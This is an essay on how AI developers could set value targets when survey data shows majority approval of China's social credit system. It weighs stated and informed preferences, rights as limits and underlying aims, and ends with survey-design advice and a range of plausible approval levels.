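In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) discusses preferences so cruel that most people think they shouldn't count. The usual response is to give the potential victims rights. Goodin thinks we should first try to clean up the preferences by examining the reasons behind them. Suppose a resident says she wants the city to deduct points from a quarrelsome neighbour for public order. If her real reason is that she dislikes him, and she also believes that dislike is no reason to punish anyone, her own principles count against her wish.

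Rights could also limit what any majority, even one of 80 percent, can authorise. On this view, some treatment wrongs a person however many others want it, and only she can give up her claim against it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI may need built-in limits against oppressive practices even where most of a society supports those practices. He adds that better information can't replace such limits, because a fully informed and consistent person may still want to harm others.

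The workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a different minimum standard. AI everywhere would have to be factually accurate, honest and lawful, but could adapt to local values beyond that. Accuracy and honesty would stop an assistant from denying that officials have punished petitioners. Lawfulness would protect the petitioners less, because a government can outlaw petitioning.

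Finally, a developer can base the target on the aims people hope a policy will serve, and leave open which policy to use. People tend to know what troubles them better than they know which policy would fix it. The best way to prevent fraud or unsafe food, for example, depends on a country's courts and police. The target would include safety from fraud, fair enforcement and convenience, without favouring blacklists over better courts.

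Gabriel discusses a related proposal, to align AI with people's interests, and observes that disagreement about the core elements of well-being is fairly narrow. But whoever names the aim can choose a broad one like "social order", which could justify almost any instrument, over one like "safety from fraud", which rules out many. Gabriel also cites a warning that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement.

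### How much the readings matter

For each position, the table shows what a developer would do with 80 percent approval of social credit if a single reading explained all of that approval.

| Position | Sincere preference | Preference falsification | Limited information | Different conceptions of order and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Record support | Record private opinion, if anyone can measure it | Record support | Record support for what respondents took the words to mean |
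| Informed preferences | Record support | Start from private opinion and check that it survives the facts | Reduce support by as much as informed people change their minds | Record support if it survives the facts |
| Rights as limits | Let the majority decide within the limits | Keep the same limits; the fear itself suggests a violation | Keep the same limits | Keep the same limits |
| Underlying aims | Record the aims, though people knowingly chose the instrument too | Record the aims and look for others that people dare not mention | Record the aims and correct beliefs about what serves them | Record the aims, which are much of what people approved of |

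The row for rights hardly changes. A developer deciding whether an assistant may help officials identify petitioners doesn't need a better list experiment, because the answer would be the same even if all the approval were sincere.

The dispute over paternalism is about whether to count people's stated preferences or their informed ones. It matters mainly in the limited-information column, and it matters more when more of the approval depends on people not knowing certain facts. In the 2019 experiment, most of the students' support remained after they learned about repression, so both sides would record support among them, at somewhat different strengths.

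Chinese respondents mostly expect convenience and security from facial recognition. The wish for convenience supports offering face payment to people who like it and another way to pay to those who don't, but it gives little support to cameras that identify passers-by. Trust in AI is even weaker evidence of which policies an assistant should favour, so it doesn't justify a particular value target under any of the four positions.

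Resignation doesn't fit any column. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less. Berlin describes people who stop wanting whatever a tyrant could take away, and compares this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Researchers could ask a resigned respondent what she would choose if she could refuse surveillance without losing anything.

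### Who speaks for the informed self

Anyone who counts informed preferences has to judge what people would think if they knew more, and can easily substitute their own opinion. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". He accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to claiming that they had therefore chosen it, because a ruler who believes this can ignore what people actually say. The Chinese authorities could use the same reasoning to claim that citizens who understood the dangers of disorder would want more monitoring.

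Yudkowsky shared some of this worry. He wrote that in everyday life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's will while Fred protests.

It is also unclear how much an outsider can know about someone's informed wishes. In an example of Railton's, a man called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but clear liquids would help him more. A doctor can work out what an informed Lonnie would want, because drinking is only a means to health. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that this is much harder with things people value for their own sake, such as music. Surveillance involves both kinds of judgment. An outsider can be fairly sure that an informed respondent would stop believing the blacklist "is just for criminals", but can't be sure how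 much privacy she would then give up for order.

Experiments reduce the need to speak for people, because researchers inform participants and then ask what they think. Someone still has to choose which facts to present, and different facts could move support in opposite directions. Letting supporters and critics each write half of the briefing would be fairer. Even then, the results describe only the participants, and applying them to anyone else involves some guesswork.

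Yudkowsky suggested that his AI should be slow to act on a wish it had only predicted, and quick to heed a predicted objection. He demoted this rule before finishing the essay because he feared it would make early mistakes too hard to correct. The rule still makes sense for an assistant, which has good reason not to recommend a scheme to people when there is evidence that they would object if informed, but little reason to promote one because it guesses they would approve.

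### The people who bear the costs

Most supporters of social credit are not on a blacklist, so part of what they approve of happens to other people. Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom. If a supporter wants safe food and also wants defaulters kept off trains, counting both preferences gives her a say over the defaulters' lives as well as her own. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses such "external" preferences, along with political and antisocial ones, as candidates for laundering (filtering out before preferences are counted).

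Giving strong feelings more weight would not protect a small minority. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Each member of the minority would then have to count at least six times as much as each member of the majority. If 80 percent approve of a scheme that hurts 1 percent, each person hurt would have to count 80 times as much as each supporter. Few people would accept such weights, and most supporters in Kostka's survey approved strongly anyway.

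The people these systems burden also have different claims. A man who ignores a court order to pay a debt he can afford has little reason to complain about being barred from flying, and his creditor goes unpaid if nobody enforces the judgment. He can still demand notice, a chance to appeal, and a penalty in proportion to what he owes. Barring executives from flying over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan is disproportionate.

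A petitioner has a much stronger claim, because she has only complained. Her claim doesn't depend on a foreign standard, since Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise state organs and file complaints against officials. Uighurs whom the state tracks with facial recognition have an even stronger claim. The authorities single them out for their ethnicity, so they can't escape the tracking by behaving differently.

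Gabriel borrows a test of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone behind the veil would have about a 1 in 110 chance of being on a blacklist. She might accept that risk in return for enforceable contracts, especially if paying her debts would usually keep her off the list. But catching criminals doesn't require sorting people by ethnicity, so it is hard to see why she would accept the risk of belonging to a minority that the police track, a risk that a Han lawyer answering a survey in Shanghai doesn't face.

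Someone who counts stated preferences can reply that majorities in democracies also impose burdens they don't expect to bear, such as prison sentences. But people in a democracy can usually campaign against laws that impose such burdens or challenge them in court. These safeguards are part of what makes it acceptable to impose the burden, and the approval of those who benefit can't replace them.

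Developers also need to be careful about which rights they treat as universal. Berlin thought the sense of privacy as sacred was scarcely older than the Renaissance, even in the West. Gabriel notes that thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have justified human rights, and that rights not to be harmed have the widest support. A worldwide ban on helping to persecute people is therefore easier to defend than a detailed right to control one's data.

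### Approval at home and AI abroad

A respondent who likes her city's social credit scheme may not want an assistant to recommend it to her neighbours, let alone to people in Nairobi. Kostka's survey asked about China, and most of her respondents wanted the central government to run the nationwide system. That preference can't guide an assistant in a country with a different government. If people support blacklists because courts are weak, a developer who applies their support to countries with good courts misreports what they wanted.

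Researchers can ask people about global rules directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which people in China, Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States chose between policy packages whose features varied at random. Citizens of all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI and tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority. This is some evidence that people can welcome a technology at home and still want shared rules for it. But the strength of these preferences varied between countries, and wanting international rules doesn't show what respondents want the rules to contain. The Chinese government also calls for international governance of AI, so all four readings apply to these Chinese answers too.

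China has about 17 percent of the world's population, so the Chinese figure affects a global average of opinion less than one might expect. If 40 percent of people elsewhere approved of social credit, an invented figure, the world average would be about 47 percent with Chinese approval at 80 percent and 43 percent with it at 55. The dispute over hidden dissent would therefore move the average by about four points. But the average wouldn't show whether people want assistants everywhere to favour such systems.

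Gabriel thinks we should look for principles for AI that people with different values could each accept as fair, though perhaps for different reasons, instead of looking for the true morality. For example, a woman in Suzhou who fears swindlers and a man in Munich who fears the state could agree that courts should be able to enforce their judgments, that anyone on a blacklist should learn why and be able to appeal, and that complaining should not be an offence. They would probably still disagree about street cameras, and a global target could leave that question to them.

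Voting is another way to settle such disagreements, but someone first has to decide who votes. China would have about 17 percent of the votes if each person had one, but only about half a percent if each member of the United Nations did. Gabriel asks whether to represent individuals or states but doesn't answer the question.

### One rule for every country

If hidden views and missing information are reasons to discount China's high approval, they are also reasons to discount survey answers in democracies. Some Americans claim to have voted when official records show they didn't, and in the 1990s political scientists used list experiments to measure racial prejudice that white Americans wouldn't admit to. Many Germans in the 2019 survey apparently mistook ordinary cameras for facial recognition, and many Europeans wrongly believe that China gives each citizen a single score.

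A fair discount therefore needs a rule that doesn't mention any country. Yudkowsky tests his own plans similarly, by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a powerful AI and wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then following that advice himself. A Western developer could ask what rule she would want a Chinese developer to apply to surveys of Americans.

Under the rule, researchers could first measure how much people conceal their views, using a list experiment on the topic itself and a placebo list. They would then give a randomly chosen group a briefing written by both sides and measure how much opinion changes.

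Suppose direct approval is 80 percent in one country and 30 percent in another. In the first, correcting for concealment lowers approval by 12 points and the briefing lowers it by another 8, to 60 percent. In the second, some people hide their approval from disapproving friends, so correcting for concealment raises it by 3 points, and the briefing raises it by another 4, to 37 percent. The gap between the countries shrinks from 50 points to 23, although the researchers used the same method in both. A rise after the briefing is plausible, since German students approved slightly more of a single citizen score after reading about its benefits and dangers.

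A global value target that draws on survey findings depends on how accurate the surveys are. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), which reviews opinion research in autocracies, notes that direct questions sometimes outperform list experiments. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that the figure from a list experiment is the true one.

Many people will object that this puts very different things on the same scale. An American who lies about voting fears embarrassment, while a Chinese critic of the government may fear the police. An American editor can drop a story but can't make every other newspaper drop it. Some of these differences are a matter of degree, and a larger measured correction accounts for them. The correction may also be smaller than critics expect, since most of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news didn't read it until someone paid them.

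Censorship also pushes everyone towards approving of the censor's own policies, whereas parties, advertisers and tabloids in a democracy push opinion in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. Surveying more people doesn't remove an error they all share. A two-sided briefing could reveal part of that error, but a few paragraphs are unlikely to undo years of one-sided news.

The best argument for a difference in kind is that approval gives a policy legitimacy partly because people were free to withhold it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that global principles for AI need deep and inclusive discussion, and are legitimate only if people already have a recognised right to speak about them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that if developers judge an AI system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, they can't tell whether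 it respects people or has shaped what they want.

Correcting the survey figure for concealment and ignorance cannot establish consent. Even if researchers found neither in China, and the 80 percent accurately described opinion, it would not amount to consent as long as people could be punished for organising against the policy. The same standard has to apply everywhere, including to undocumented migrants in a democracy who are afraid to criticise the police. The size of the figure should therefore depend on the measured corrections, but what it can justify should depend on how free people are to object.

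### What to ask and what to leave open

For anyone who counts stated preferences, question wording matters most. A question should name the operator, the behaviour, the penalty and the means of appeal, and offer an answer such as "I don't like it, but I can live with it". To learn about informed preferences, researchers should ask people before and after a briefing, and ask a comparison group twice without a briefing. To learn about aims, they could ask people to choose between several remedies for the same problem, since a person who approves of a blacklist might prefer faster courts.

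Where rights set the limits, researchers need to hear from the people who bear the burdens and report their answers separately. Researchers could sample defaulters from the list of names that the Supreme People's Court publishes. Petitioners and Uighurs are harder to ask because answering could endanger them. Interviews with people who have left China are safer, though emigrants may differ from those who stayed.

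Developers should also use a range instead of the 80 percent figure. Corrections borrowed from other topics put private approval of social credit between 52 and 76 percent. The studies that gave students more information suggest a further drop in approval of roughly 10 to 24 points. Subtracting this drop as well gives a range of 28 to 66 percent. This estimate is crude because the students weren't typical and the subtraction may double-count people who both hide their doubts and change their minds. The range still shows which decisions depend on the true level of approval.

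A developer can decide now that an assistant won't help find petitioners, but will explain how to appeal against a listing and help users avoid fraud, because these decisions would be right whether approval is at the low or high end of the range. The developer should wait before treating the scoring of residents as something the Chinese public has endorsed, because the range includes both minority and majority support. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to leave a problem pending rather than guess when people's wishes were too muddled to predict.

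Even a good answer will go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises methods that adopt one set of values as a fixed target, because users and societies change. Most of the evidence on social credit dates from 2018 to 2020.

When a developer defers a decision, the assistant still has to answer users, and people who want stronger enforcement may find its caution unhelpful. The developer should therefore publish what evidence would settle the question and when the company will revisit the decision.
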